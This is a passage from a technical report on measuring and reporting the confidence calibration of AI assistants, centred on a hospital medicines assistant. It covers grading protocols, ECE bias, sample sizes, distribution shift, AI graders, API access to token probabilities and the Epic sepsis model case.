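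### 5. Grade the answers without sight of the score

A pharmacist grading an answer may check it less carefully after seeing a score of 0.97. The graders should therefore receive displayed and undisplayed answers in random order, without the score or the model version. Someone should also remove phrases such as "I am almost certain" from the answers before grading.

Grades from the pharmacist's ordinary queue don't meet this condition, because the pharmacist knows that everything in the queue scored below 0.80. For difficult questions, graders can write down the correct dose before they read the assistant's answer, which takes longer but makes them less likely to accept a plausible mistake.

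### 6. Compute the metrics, with intervals

#### Is the average confidence too high?

Suppose pharmacists grade 100 answers with an average confidence of 95%, and 87 are right. The assistant looks overconfident by 8 points, but some of that could be luck. The Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion, shows how much. With p as the share correct, n as the number of answers and z as 1.96 for 95% confidence:

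centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = (0.87 + 0.019) ÷ 1.038 = 0.856

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n) = 0.066

The interval runs from 79% to 92%. It excludes 95%, so the assistant is overconfident, by between 3 and 16 points. If 91 answers had been right, the interval would have run from 84% to just over 95%, and the test could not have ruled out good calibration.

#### Is the error rate low enough?

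To show that fewer than 10% of displayed answers are wrong, the hospital asks how likely its result would be if the true rate were exactly 10%. With 29 answers, the chance of no errors is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. With 28, it is 5.2%, which is just too high for 95% confidence. If one answer is wrong, the hospital needs 46:

0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.008 + 0.040 = 0.048

The table shows the smallest number of graded answers that is enough for other limits.

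| Error rate to rule out | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These minimums are risky to plan around, because a good assistant will often fail such a small test. An assistant with a true error rate of 5% has a 23% chance of getting 29 answers in a row right. With 200 graded answers, the hospital can allow 12 errors, and the same assistant passes about 80% of the time.

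The hospital also has to decide how many answers to grade before it starts. Suppose it grades 29, finds one error and then grades 17 more, hoping to reach 46 with no further mistakes. Allowing this extension raises the probability of approving an assistant with a 10% error rate from 4.7% to 7.2%.

#### Why ECE is too high on small samples

ECE counts every gap between confidence and accuracy as an error, including gaps that arise by chance. In a bin of n answers from a perfectly calibrated model with confidence p, the average chance gap is about:

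0.80 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Even a perfectly calibrated model would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of about 0.10 if it were measured on 100 answers spread evenly over ten confidence bins. Each bin would have only ten answers, so its accuracy would differ from its average confidence by chance. The expected gap is about 0.055 in the bin around 0.95 and 0.126 in the bin around 0.55, and the average over all ten bins is 0.10. With 1,000 answers, each bin has ten times as many, so the gaps shrink by a factor of √10 and the ECE falls to about 0.03.

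*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the bias is larger for models that are better calibrated. A perfectly calibrated model has a true ECE of zero, so chance can only raise the estimate. A badly calibrated model's average ECE depends less on sample size. In *The Confidence Trap* (2026), the average ECE of DeepSeek-8B on one dataset fell only from 0.263 with 50 cases to 0.240 with 500, although the spread between samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008.

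According to *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), the bias also shrinks as accuracy rises, for models that are right at least half the time. Two wards with the same number of graded answers and equally good calibration could therefore have different ECEs just because one ward's questions are harder.

A simulation shows how much of an ECE could be due to chance. A computer marks each answer right or wrong at random, using the model's confidence in that answer as the probability of its being right, then calculates the ECE. It repeats this several hundred times. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a group of 25 yes-or-no questions had a high ECE of 0.154. The simulated ECE of a perfectly calibrated model was at least 0.195 in 5% of runs, so the result was not evidence of poor calibration.

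*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) offers an estimator that avoids most of the upward bias. It fits a recalibration map on some answers and measures how much the map improves the confidence scores on others. Chance patterns in the first group don't help on the second, so the estimate is on average no higher than the true error. The estimator also gives separate figures for overconfidence and underconfidence. In tests on two-way classifiers whose calibration error was known, most methods that fitted and measured on the same answers gave estimates that were too high in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. The classifiers used tabular data, so the exact rates may differ for language models.

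An ordinary confidence interval around ECE doesn't remove the bias. People often calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling the graded answers, but this adds chance variation, which raises ECE further. After recalibration, Laya's ECE averaged over question types was 0.073, with an interval from 0.068 to 0.127. The added variation probably explains why the estimate is near the bottom of the interval. A deployer with a few hundred answers will learn more from mean confidence minus accuracy, which can be positive or negative and doesn't have this bias.

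#### What clinical statisticians recommend

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they test models that predict a patient's risk. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, recommend a sample in which the predicted outcome occurs at least 100 times, and ideally 200 or more. The assistant's wrong answers are usually rarer than its right ones, so they are the outcome to count. If 10% of its answers are wrong, finding 100 wrong answers requires grading about 1,000.

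Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point. They simulated 100 validation studies, each with 100 patients, of a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate. The model was perfectly calibrated in the simulation, but where it predicted a 90% risk, the observed rate of deterioration ranged from about 60% to 100% between studies.

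They calculated that a proper test of this model needs at least 949 patients, or 999 if 5% of outcomes are likely to be missing. With 949 patients, the calibration curves from different studies mostly stayed within 5 to 15 points of each other. With 2,137, the spread was still 5 to 10 points, so more than doubling the number of patients narrowed it only a little.

The 949 is for checking the whole curve. At a minimum, Riley and colleagues say, the curve should be precise near the thresholds that people use for decisions. To estimate the accuracy of answers in a band where about 90% are right, the hospital can use:

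number of answers = 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.96 ÷ margin)²

This gives 139 answers for a margin of 5 points, 385 for 3 points and 865 for 2 points. Each type of question measured separately needs its own sample of that size.

#### Which figures to report together

Measuring calibration separately for each type of question can be worth the effort. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with eleven or more options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. The two errors partly cancelled out, so its ECE over all 1,065 questions looks acceptable at 0.073.

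A low ECE can also hide poor ranking, as it did for model A's constant scores. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to improve the stated confidence of models that answer questions about medical images. On one dataset, a prompting method had an ECE of 0.050 and an AUROC of 0.693, while the researchers' own training method had an ECE of 0.184 and an AUROC of 0.926. The prompting method moved most scores close to the model's average accuracy. Its Brier score was worse (0.196 compared with 0.111), though part of that difference came from the trained model's higher accuracy. Reporting ECE, AUROC and Brier score together makes this kind of problem visible.

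### 7. Keep, recalibrate or drop the score

In the earlier example, 12 of 200 displayed answers were wrong, just few enough for the threshold to meet a 10% limit. Suppose the average confidence across all 200 was 97%. That is above the Wilson interval for accuracy, which runs from 90% to 96.5%, so the scores are too high. The hospital can keep the threshold, but it shouldn't show nurses the percentages.

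If the scores rank answers well but are systematically too high or too low, the hospital can fit a recalibration map or move the threshold. It then has to test the correction on graded answers that it didn't use to choose it. A random split of the same month's answers can be too easy a test. For Laya, recalibration reduced the average ECE over question types from 0.143 to 0.073 on a random split, but only to 0.099 when the researchers held out a whole dataset at a time. Holding out one ward, or the most recent month, would give the hospital a more realistic result.

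Setting a separate threshold for each type of question may work nearly as well as recalibration. With a target error rate of 10%, Laya could answer 6.9% of questions using a single threshold on its original scores. Recalibrating the scores for each type of question raised this to 46.3%, and using separate thresholds on the original scores raised it to 45.4%.

If AUROC is close to 0.5, the hospital should drop the score, since adjusting it won't make it better at finding errors. On the hardest dataset used by Senoglu and colleagues, every method had an AUROC of about 0.5, even the one that reduced the ECE from 0.656 to 0.184. For questions like these, the hospital would have to send every answer to the pharmacist or find another way to detect errors.

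### Why ungraded answers can't settle the matter

Grading is expensive, while ungraded questions and scores cost almost nothing. But Afrin and Shihab's proof implies that two hospitals with identical questions and scores can still differ in accuracy, for example because they follow different dosing rules. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that accuracy in a new domain can be worked out without knowing the correct answers only if some assumption about how that domain differs from the original one determines how the correct answers there depend on the questions.

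Different assumptions can lead to very different results. Suppose an assistant gets half the answers right in a vendor's test, and gives a high score to 80% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. High-scoring answers are then right 80% of the time, and low-scoring ones 20% of the time. At the hospital, 65% of answers get a high score.

- Under **covariate shift**, the questions change but a given question has the same chance of a right answer as before. If this also holds for each score, accuracy at the hospital is 0.65 × 0.80 + 0.35 × 0.20, or 59%.
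- Under **label shift**, the proportion of right answers changes, but right answers still get a high score 80% of the time and wrong ones 20% of the time. Accuracy a then has to satisfy 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.65, which gives 75%.

High-scoring answers are 80% accurate under the first assumption and 92% accurate under the second. The hospital's ungraded data fit both assumptions equally well, and both could be wrong.

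Methods that need no labels from the new domain rely on assumptions about how it differs from the original one. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) assumes that the mix of inputs changes but the probability of each label for a given input does not. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the frequency of each label changes but the distribution of inputs within each label does not. Garg and colleagues propose a simpler method, which predicts accuracy in the new domain. Using labelled test cases from the original domain, they choose a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. They then predict that accuracy in the new domain will equal the share of new cases above the same threshold. On a range of benchmarks, the method's estimates were two to four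 times as accurate as those of earlier methods, but Garg and colleagues also prove that it must fail for some kinds of change.

Hedna's method assumes that a model is better at judging whether an answer is true than at stating its confidence in it. Training on those judgments as new questions came in, without graded answers, reduced the ECE of four small models by 56% to 78%. But the judgments can also be poor, as Matta and colleagues found for P(True) in the model they tested.

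*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) shows how badly a score can fail in a new domain. The paper's small trained predictor estimates whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On an outside benchmark, its ECE was 0.81. The predictor was right 14% of the time with its original threshold and 87% of the time with a threshold chosen on the new data. One correction method that needs no labels relied on the share of positive predictions at the original threshold, which was itself wrong.

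### When outcomes exist only for some cases

Pharmacists normally review only the answers that score below 0.80, so the accuracy of the rest is unknown. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Suppose the reviewed answers are 30% of the total, and 60% of them are right. Accuracy over all answers could be anywhere from 18% (0.3 × 0.6), if every unreviewed answer is wrong, to 88%, if every unreviewed answer is right. Reviewing more answers that score below 0.80 won't narrow this range.

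Grading a small random sample of the displayed answers does narrow it. If the assistant displays 7,000 answers a month, a 3% sample contains 210, which is enough for the tests above.

In other fields, the decision prevents anyone from learning the outcome. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of fraud detection, where a company finds out that a purchase was fraudulent only if it lets the purchase go through. A bank could approve a small random share of purchases it would normally decline, but would have to accept the losses. Otherwise, it can measure calibration only for the purchases it approves, and should say so.

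### When outcomes arrive months later

Measuring calibration only on finished cases overcounts whichever outcome comes sooner. Suppose a law firm's AI assistant gives each of 100 claims a 70% chance of success. Courts dismiss 30 within three months, and the other 70 succeed a year later. The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but after three months every resolved claim has failed. The firm should therefore follow all the claims from a given month until nearly all have ended, and report how many are still open.

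By then, the vendor may have replaced the model. The firm can run the new version on the old claims, using only the documents that existed at the time, but the new model's training data may include the results. Until enough new outcomes arrive, experienced lawyers can judge whether each prediction was reasonable. Before relying on those judgments again, the firm should compare them with the actual outcomes.

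### When graders disagree

Grading mistakes can make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose 95% of answers are right, and the assistant gives each a confidence of 95%. If graders misjudge 5% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, the share they mark correct is:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

The assistant then appears overconfident by 4.5 points. Santilli and colleagues show that random grading errors make AUROC noisier and can pull it towards 0.5 without favouring any confidence method. Grading errors that correlate with the confidence score, such as wrongly marking long answers as incorrect, favour some methods over others.

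At least two pharmacists should independently grade part of the sample, with a third settling disagreements. If they often disagree for the same reason, the rule is probably unclear. If they understand the rule and still disagree, the hospital can define confidence as the chance that a randomly chosen pharmacist would accept the answer. It then has to keep the individual grades, since a majority vote would turn an answer that 60% of pharmacists accept into one that looks entirely correct.

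The score has to predict the same judgment that human graders report, such as whether they would accept an answer. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) adjusted AI graders' scores to match workers' average ratings. Using a cut-off on those scores to predict the share of answers that workers would accept gave a median error of 10.7 percentage points. Calibrating directly to the chance of acceptance reduced the overall error to at most 0.1 points. But predicting the same chance for every answer did about equally well, so the small error didn't show that the scores could tell good answers from bad.

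### When another model does the grading

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but someone has to compare its grades with people's. Overall agreement is a poor check because if 95% of displayed answers are correct, a grader that marks every answer correct will agree with the pharmacists 95% of the time without finding any errors.

The hospital needs two figures from a sample that pharmacists have also graded: the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the share of wrong answers that it accepts. It can then correct the grader's result:

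accuracy = (share accepted − share of wrong answers accepted) ÷ (share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted)

Suppose the grader accepts 87% of 2,000 answers, and the checks show that it accepts 97% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. Accuracy is then (0.87 − 0.30) ÷ (0.97 − 0.30), or 85%. If the two acceptance rates were only 10 percentage points apart, a one-point error in the numerator would change the result by 10 percentage points.

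*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes another correction, which subtracts the grader's average error on the shared sample. If the grader accepts 88% of that sample and pharmacists accept 85%, the hospital subtracts 3 points from 87% and gets 84%. Both methods need an interval that accounts for the uncertainty from the small human-graded sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) notes that most published evaluations with AI graders give no interval.

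A grader that works on one model's answers may not work on another's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured the gap between the two acceptance rates on biology questions. The gap was 0.38 when Mistral Large graded Qwen 2.5 7B, but 0.09 when it graded Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, applying the same correction to both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate. The hospital should repeat the check whenever the assistant's model changes. It should also check high-scoring and low-scoring answers separately, because a grader may be more likely to accept wrong answers that sound certain.

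After this checking, an AI grader may save little human work. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, with one model grading the other's answers. Only six pairs needed fewer human grades than having people grade a random sample, and none did on a harder test with images. Claude Sonnet 5 graded GPT-5.5's answers with 84% accuracy, but using it took about four times as many human grades as random sampling for the same precision. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* also found no consistent saving. Santilli and colleagues still prefer AI graders to word-overlap rules, but advise against using the same model to grade answers and produce the confidence scores, since it may make the same mistakes in both roles.

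### When to measure again

Calibration needs to be measured again after any change to the model, system prompt, search program, document collection or confidence signal, and after retraining, even on similar data. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) found ECEs between 4.1% and 9.6% for different amounts of training data, and repeated runs on the same amount differed by about as much.

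Changes outside the product can also make a new validation necessary. The covid-19 model that Riley and colleagues discuss performed well on 8,239 patients in London, but they say it needs another validation because vaccines and new treatments have since arrived. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* cites a 2026 preprint by Santillana in which a triage model's ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.40 over time.

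Two routine checks can catch unannounced changes. The vendor can rerun a fixed set of questions every week, using saved copies of the documents, and compare the scores. The hospital can keep grading a random sample of displayed answers. Together with a log of question types, these checks help identify the cause of a change.

| What changed | Fixed set of questions | New graded answers |
|---|---|---|
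| More specialist questions | Scores stay the same | The overall error rate changes, but the rate for each type of question at a given score does not |
| New model version or system prompt | Scores shift on a particular date | Error rates may change for every type of question |
| Lower maximum dose for one drug | Scores stay the same | Errors rise for that drug only |
| Stricter graders | Scores stay the same | Errors rise for every type, and old answers also fail when graded again |

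The sample has to be large enough to detect a problem in time. Suppose the usual error rate among displayed answers is 5%, and it doubles to 10%. If pharmacists grade 50 answers a month and investigate when they find six or more errors, they have only a 38% chance of noticing the change in its first month. If they grade 200 answers a month and investigate at 17 or more errors, the chance rises to 79%, with a false alarm about one month in forty.

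## Who in the chain is able to measure calibration

No organisation in the chain has all six things needed to measure the assistant's calibration: real cases, grades for the answers, the confidence scores, the product exactly as nurses use it, some statistical skill, and permission to share the results.

| | Developer | Integrator | Deployer | Outside evaluator | End user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
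| Representative cases | Traffic from its own chat product, but little from any one ward | Customers' questions, if contracts let it read them | Yes | Only what deployers supply | Their own questions |
| Correctness labels | For test questions | Complaints and feedback | Can produce them from staff or patient records | Can pay graders | For an occasional case |
| Confidence signal | Every kind | What the developer's interface returns | What the product displays or logs | The same as any customer | A number on the screen, if any |
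| Exact configuration | The model, but not the vendor's prompt or documents | Yes, apart from changes behind the interface | Can run it but not inspect it | Only with the vendor's help | Can use it but not inspect it |
| Statistical skill | Yes | Varies | Common in large hospitals, rare in small clinics | Yes | Rarely |
| Permission to share results | For its own tests | Needs customers' consent | Depends on patient privacy and the vendor's contract | Usually, for its own questions | For their own experience |

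Together, the hospital and the vendor can supply most of what is needed to measure calibration. The vendor records the score and the version of every component, and the hospital's pharmacists grade the answers. But if the contract keeps the results private, the next hospital to buy the product has to repeat the measurement.

*Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) reviewed 78 studies. Forty-nine used commercial models through an interface, but only nine involved real clinical use, and nine described monitoring after deployment.

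### Which interfaces return token probabilities

The interfaces for the newest commercial models often don't return the token probabilities that token confidence requires.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 models | Not available |
| Gemini 4 models | Unclear |
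| Open-weight models, such as Gemma 4 | Available to anyone who runs the model, and from some hosts |

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for programmers, tells customers to remove requests for token probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have a "none" setting. The guide doesn't cover the newer GPT-6.2 models, so a vendor would have to send a test request to find out whether they return token probabilities.

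Switching off reasoning to get a score changes the system being tested. The model may give different answers, and its confidence may vary less with the difficulty of the question, as it did for the chat models in LifeEval. With reasoning on, token probabilities would be harder to interpret, because once the model has reasoned its way to an answer of 10 mg, it may give "10 mg" a probability near 1 in its final answer even if its reasoning was very uncertain.

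Customers have also had trouble with settings that should work. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. All four returned the probability of the chosen token, but three produced a server error when the user asked for two or more alternatives. A vendor using P(True), which needs two alternatives, could have been unable to compute its confidence score. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user got no probabilities after requiring answers in a fixed data format. OpenAI may have since fixed these faults, and one user later got 20 alternatives from GPT-5.4.

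Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its cloud platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Users of the Gemini 3 previews later reported that requests for them had stopped working from one day to the next (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). In August 2026, a customer asked about this on Google's forum, and the reply was that 3.X models intentionally no longer return them (J_Kvt, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

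J_Kvt could still get token probabilities from Gemini 2.5 Flash. But since December 1, 2026, Google's Gemini API has sent requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which republishes Google's announcements.

Google's documentation doesn't make clear whether Gemini 4 can return alternatives for each token. *Generate content with the Gemini API* lists a setting that returns up to 20, but doesn't specify which models accept it. Google's newer Interactions API lacked the setting when a user compared the two APIs in *Missing logprobs support in Next Gen "Interactions" API (GenerationConfig_2)*.

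Anthropic didn't offer token probabilities for its Claude models through 2025, so a vendor using Claude would need to check whether they're available before designing a product that depends on them. With an open-weight model, the vendor can run the model itself and calculate any score it likes, or pay a host such as EmpirioLabs, which lists token probabilities among the features of its Gemma 4 service.

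### What the alternatives cost

A vendor without token probabilities can still ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage, or compare its answers when the same question is repeated. The table assumes that each question takes 3,000 input tokens, including the system prompt and retrieved pages, and 1,000 output tokens, including reasoning. A stated percentage adds about 10 output tokens. The table uses the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* and Google's prices from December 2026.

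| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | One answer | Added cost of a stated percentage | Ten answers to the same question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $0.08 | $0.0005 | $0.80 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | $4 / $20 | $0.032 | $0.0002 | $0.32 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | $1.50 / $7.50 | $0.012 | Under $0.0001 | $0.12 |

For a hospital with 10,000 questions a month, getting ten answers to each would raise the monthly bill from $800 to $8,000 with Astra, or from $120 to $1,200 with Hydrogen. Some earlier Gemini models could return several answers to one request, and Google charged for the input only once. At Carbon's prices, charging this way would cut the cost of ten answers from $0.32 to $0.21, but Google tells customers moving to Gemini 4 to stop asking for more than one answer per request.

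Taking fewer samples saves money but makes the score coarser. With three samples, agreement can only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1, so a threshold of 0.80 would require all three to match.

Vendors have also lost some control over how much the samples vary. The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks tokens. OpenAI tells customers to remove it for models with reasoning on, and Google does the same for Gemini 4. If a developer made sampling less random, repeated answers would agree more often and the scores would rise, even if the answers were no more accurate.

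The hospital can test whether repeated answers help by collecting ten answers to each of 200 graded questions, which would cost $160 with Astra, and comparing the agreement scores with the stated percentages. If the percentages work about as well, it can use those instead of paying for repeated answers to every question.

Google has also released Gemini Decision 1, a model for decisions with a fixed set of possible answers. The November 2026 announcement describes its decisions as "calibrated" but gives no calibration error and describes no test. The model could suit a question such as "Is this dose within the range on this page?", but a hospital would have to check its scores as it would any other model's.

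### When the model changes behind the interface

A calibration measurement loses much of its value when the developer replaces the model, which can happen within weeks. Google (2026) released Gemini 3.7 Flash on August 13 and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash on October 8. Google announced the switch in its release notes the same day. It released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13 and will start sending requests for that model to Gemini 4 Carbon on December 15.

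Google gave two weeks' notice of the change to Argon and assured customers that existing software would keep working, but the confidence scores may still change. In Artificial Analysis's tests, Argon guessed much less often than Carbon when it didn't know the answer.

These changes are public, but a hospital may never hear of them because the announcement goes to programmers who use the interface, and the hospital's contract is with the vendor. Google's interface returns the name of the model that produced each answer, so the vendor can record it and pass it on. A name such as "gemini-3.5-flash" may not reveal a smaller update released under the same name, but the vendor's weekly rerun of a fixed set of questions could.

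A vendor can also choose a model version that will stay available longer. Google's cloud platform follows a separate schedule and will keep Gemini 3.8 Flash available until at least September 2, 2027, a year after its release. OpenAI offers dated versions of some models and plans to shut down the November 2025 version of GPT-5.1 on April 1, 2027. A hospital could require such a version in its contract, along with enough notice of any replacement to measure calibration again.

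Google warns that it's hard to predict whether an application will need changes for a new model, and advises customers to repeat their earlier evaluations. A vendor also can't transfer its fine-tuning to a new version of Gemini. It has to fine-tune the new version separately, which can change the scores again.

### What only the developer or the deployer can do

The developer of a closed model is usually the only organisation with the base version. It can therefore show whether post-training caused the overconfidence, and can correct scores with the base model's probabilities, as Tan and colleagues did with open models. It also knows whether it trained the model to state its confidence accurately, and on which subjects. It can test many domains under one protocol before anyone buys the model, which would show a children's hospital whether the model is poorly calibrated on questions about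 children's doses.

The deployer can find out whether an answer was right for the case at hand. Suppose the assistant gives the usual dose of an antibiotic, but the patient needs half that much because of poor kidney function. A vendor reading the log would see only the question and a reasonable answer. The hospital can look up the patient's blood tests and see that the pharmacist later changed the prescription.

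Feedback buttons are a poor substitute for measuring calibration. Google suggests comparing the old and new models by how often users give a thumbs-up or override the output. But a nurse who asks for a dose usually doesn't know the right one, so a thumbs-up may show only that the answer looked plausible. A pharmacist's override is better evidence, though pharmacists see only some of the answers.

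### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have faced a similar problem with a simpler kind of model. Epic Systems, a US company that sells electronic health record software, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic fitted the original version, a statistical formula, on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

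*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so about seven in eight were false alarms. It missed 1,709 (67%) of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis.

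The drop in AUROC concerns ranking, not calibration. The rates of false alerts and missed cases don't measure calibration either, because they depend on the ranking, the threshold and how common sepsis is. The researchers also reported poor calibration, which a recalibration map might have corrected. The case is therefore strong evidence that a vendor's performance figures may not hold at a particular hospital, but weaker evidence about calibration.

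The measurement protocols also differed, with Epic using billing codes to identify sepsis and the Michigan team using clinical criteria. The timing of predictions matters too, because a model can score well by flagging patients whom doctors are already treating. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) reports an AUROC of 0.62 when counting only predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. When counting only predictions made before doctors appeared to suspect sepsis, it reports that the model did no better than chance.

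Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one US network and found that its AUROC ranged from about 0.55 to 0.73 across them.

Epic responded to the Michigan study by saying the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital needs to before using it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changing its definition of when sepsis begins and making it rely less on doctors' antibiotic orders. The company also began advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients' data before using it. Local training could improve performance, but it makes central testing harder, because if each hospital has its own version, a figure from one hospital applies to a model that no other hospital uses.

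Calibration was also easier to measure for sepsis predictions than it is for a medicines assistant. Patients' records eventually show who developed sepsis, so a hospital can label thousands of predictions from data it already has. The assistant's answer about a dose has no label until a pharmacist grades it.

### Central or local testing

One view is that developers should publish calibration results for each domain. A single test could serve every customer, including those that can't run their own, and the developer has access to every confidence signal. But a domain such as medicine is much broader than a ward, and the developer's test wouldn't include the vendor's prompt or the hospital's documents. Performance varied widely across the nine hospitals even though the model and the task were the same. Domain results would still help a hospital choose between models and decide which kinds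 of question to test most carefully.

In *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue that each hospital should test a model before using it and keep testing it afterwards. The evidence on sepsis supports this, and only local testing covers the whole product on the deployer's own cases.

But small deployers may not have enough cases to measure calibration. A clinic where the assistant displays 60 answers a month would need more than three months to collect 200. Gemini 3.7 Flash was available through Google's Gemini API for only eight weeks, so it would have been gone before the clinic had enough answers to grade. Similarly, a hospital checking the sepsis model with 1,500 admissions a year would see only about 105 sepsis cases at Michigan's rate of 7%, which barely meets the minimum that Collins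 and colleagues recommend.

Shared testing bodies could help with this. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) proposes a US network of them. Nigam Shah and Michael Pencina co-wrote both this proposal and the paper on local validation, so supporting one doesn't require rejecting the other. A shared body could employ statisticians, train graders and negotiate with vendors for access to scores, which a small clinic could hardly do alone.

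A result from pooled data may not hold at a particular site. Suppose twenty clinics use the same assistant and each has ten displayed answers graded. If 12 of the 200 answers are wrong, the assistant passes a test for an error rate below 10%. But five of those errors could come from one clinic, where half the graded answers were wrong. A breakdown by clinic would reveal that, but it would be much less useful for a clinic with two errors in ten, because a clinic with a true error rate of 6% would have at least that many about 12% of the time by chance.

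A deployer with enough cases should base its threshold mainly on a local test, and can use results from developers and shared bodies to decide where to look for problems. A small clinic can join a pooled test if the other sites use the same version, prompt and documents, but it should keep grading some of the answers displayed to its own staff. If it can do neither, it has no sound basis for using a score of 0.80 to decide which answers go unchecked. It could still use the assistant to find the right page in the medicines list and have staff read the dose from it.

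## What would have to be reported

Even a hospital that runs its own tests of the assistant needs information from the vendor and the developer to decide which product to buy, which kinds of question to test most carefully and when to test again. A developer that has run a calibration test already has much of this information, but a single published figure leaves most of it out.

### Why one calibration error isn't enough

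Models F and G both state 90% confidence in every answer. Their developers test them on the same 1,000 questions.

| | Model F | Model G |
|---|---|---|
| Routine questions right | 720 of 800 (90%) | 760 of 800 (95%) |
| Specialist questions right | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| All questions right | 900 of 1,000 | 900 of 1,000 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Expected accuracy if half the questions are specialist | 90% | 82.5% |

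A hospital that sees only the ECE can't tell F from G. If it also sees the results for each type of question, it can weight them by its own mix of questions, as in the earlier example where accuracy at a score of 0.9 fell from 90% to 75.6%. Most models vary their confidence, so the hospital needs the accuracy for each type of question at each level of confidence.

It also needs the counts. With 140 right out of 200, the 95% interval for G's accuracy on specialist questions runs from 63% to 76%. With 14 right out of 20, the accuracy is still 70%, but the interval runs from 48% to 86%, which is too wide to be much use.

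Such a table can still mislead. If the developer didn't test a type of question, the hospital can at least see that it is missing. But the hospital's specialist questions may also be harder than the developer's, or its dosing rules may have changed. The vendor's fine-tuning or system prompt may have raised the scores, so that 0.9 in the product corresponds to 0.8 in the developer's test. In these cases the table would look complete, and only graded answers from the product would show that it was wrong.

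### Two proposals from researchers

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, whose review found no calibration results for nine model families, want every benchmark result to include a calibration score beside the main one. Leaderboards would add a column for it, and peer reviewers would treat its absence as a flaw, like leaving out basic training settings. They also want each report to say which confidence signal was used. They mention a related proposal by Kalai and colleagues to penalize a confident wrong answer more than "I don't know". Most benchmarks now give both a score of zero, which rewards guessing.

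An extra column would make models much easier to compare, and a developer could add one quickly. But if the column contained one ECE per benchmark, F and G would still look the same.

Kim and Kang propose a checklist for studies that compare a model's stated confidence with its token confidence. Each item comes from an experiment in which a measurement choice affected the results. In the table, "the gap" is the difference between the ECEs of the two signals.

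| Item | What to report | Effect in their tests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The prompt and sampling settings that produced the answer | Changing the instruction moved the gap by 0.175 on average |
| Scored answer | Whether the score and the grade both refer to the model's own answer | Scoring the reference answer instead lowered token confidence by 0.458 under the full prompt |
| Context | All the text before the answer when token confidence is measured | The signal with the lower ECE changed in 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset |
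| Token formula | How the token probabilities are combined | Moved the gap by 0.05 to 0.06 |
| Correctness rule | The rule and the answer format | An exact-match rule moved the gap by 0.181 in one context and 0.005 in another |
| Metrics | A ranking measure beside ECE, and how ECE was estimated | The ECE estimator moved the gap by at most 0.027 |
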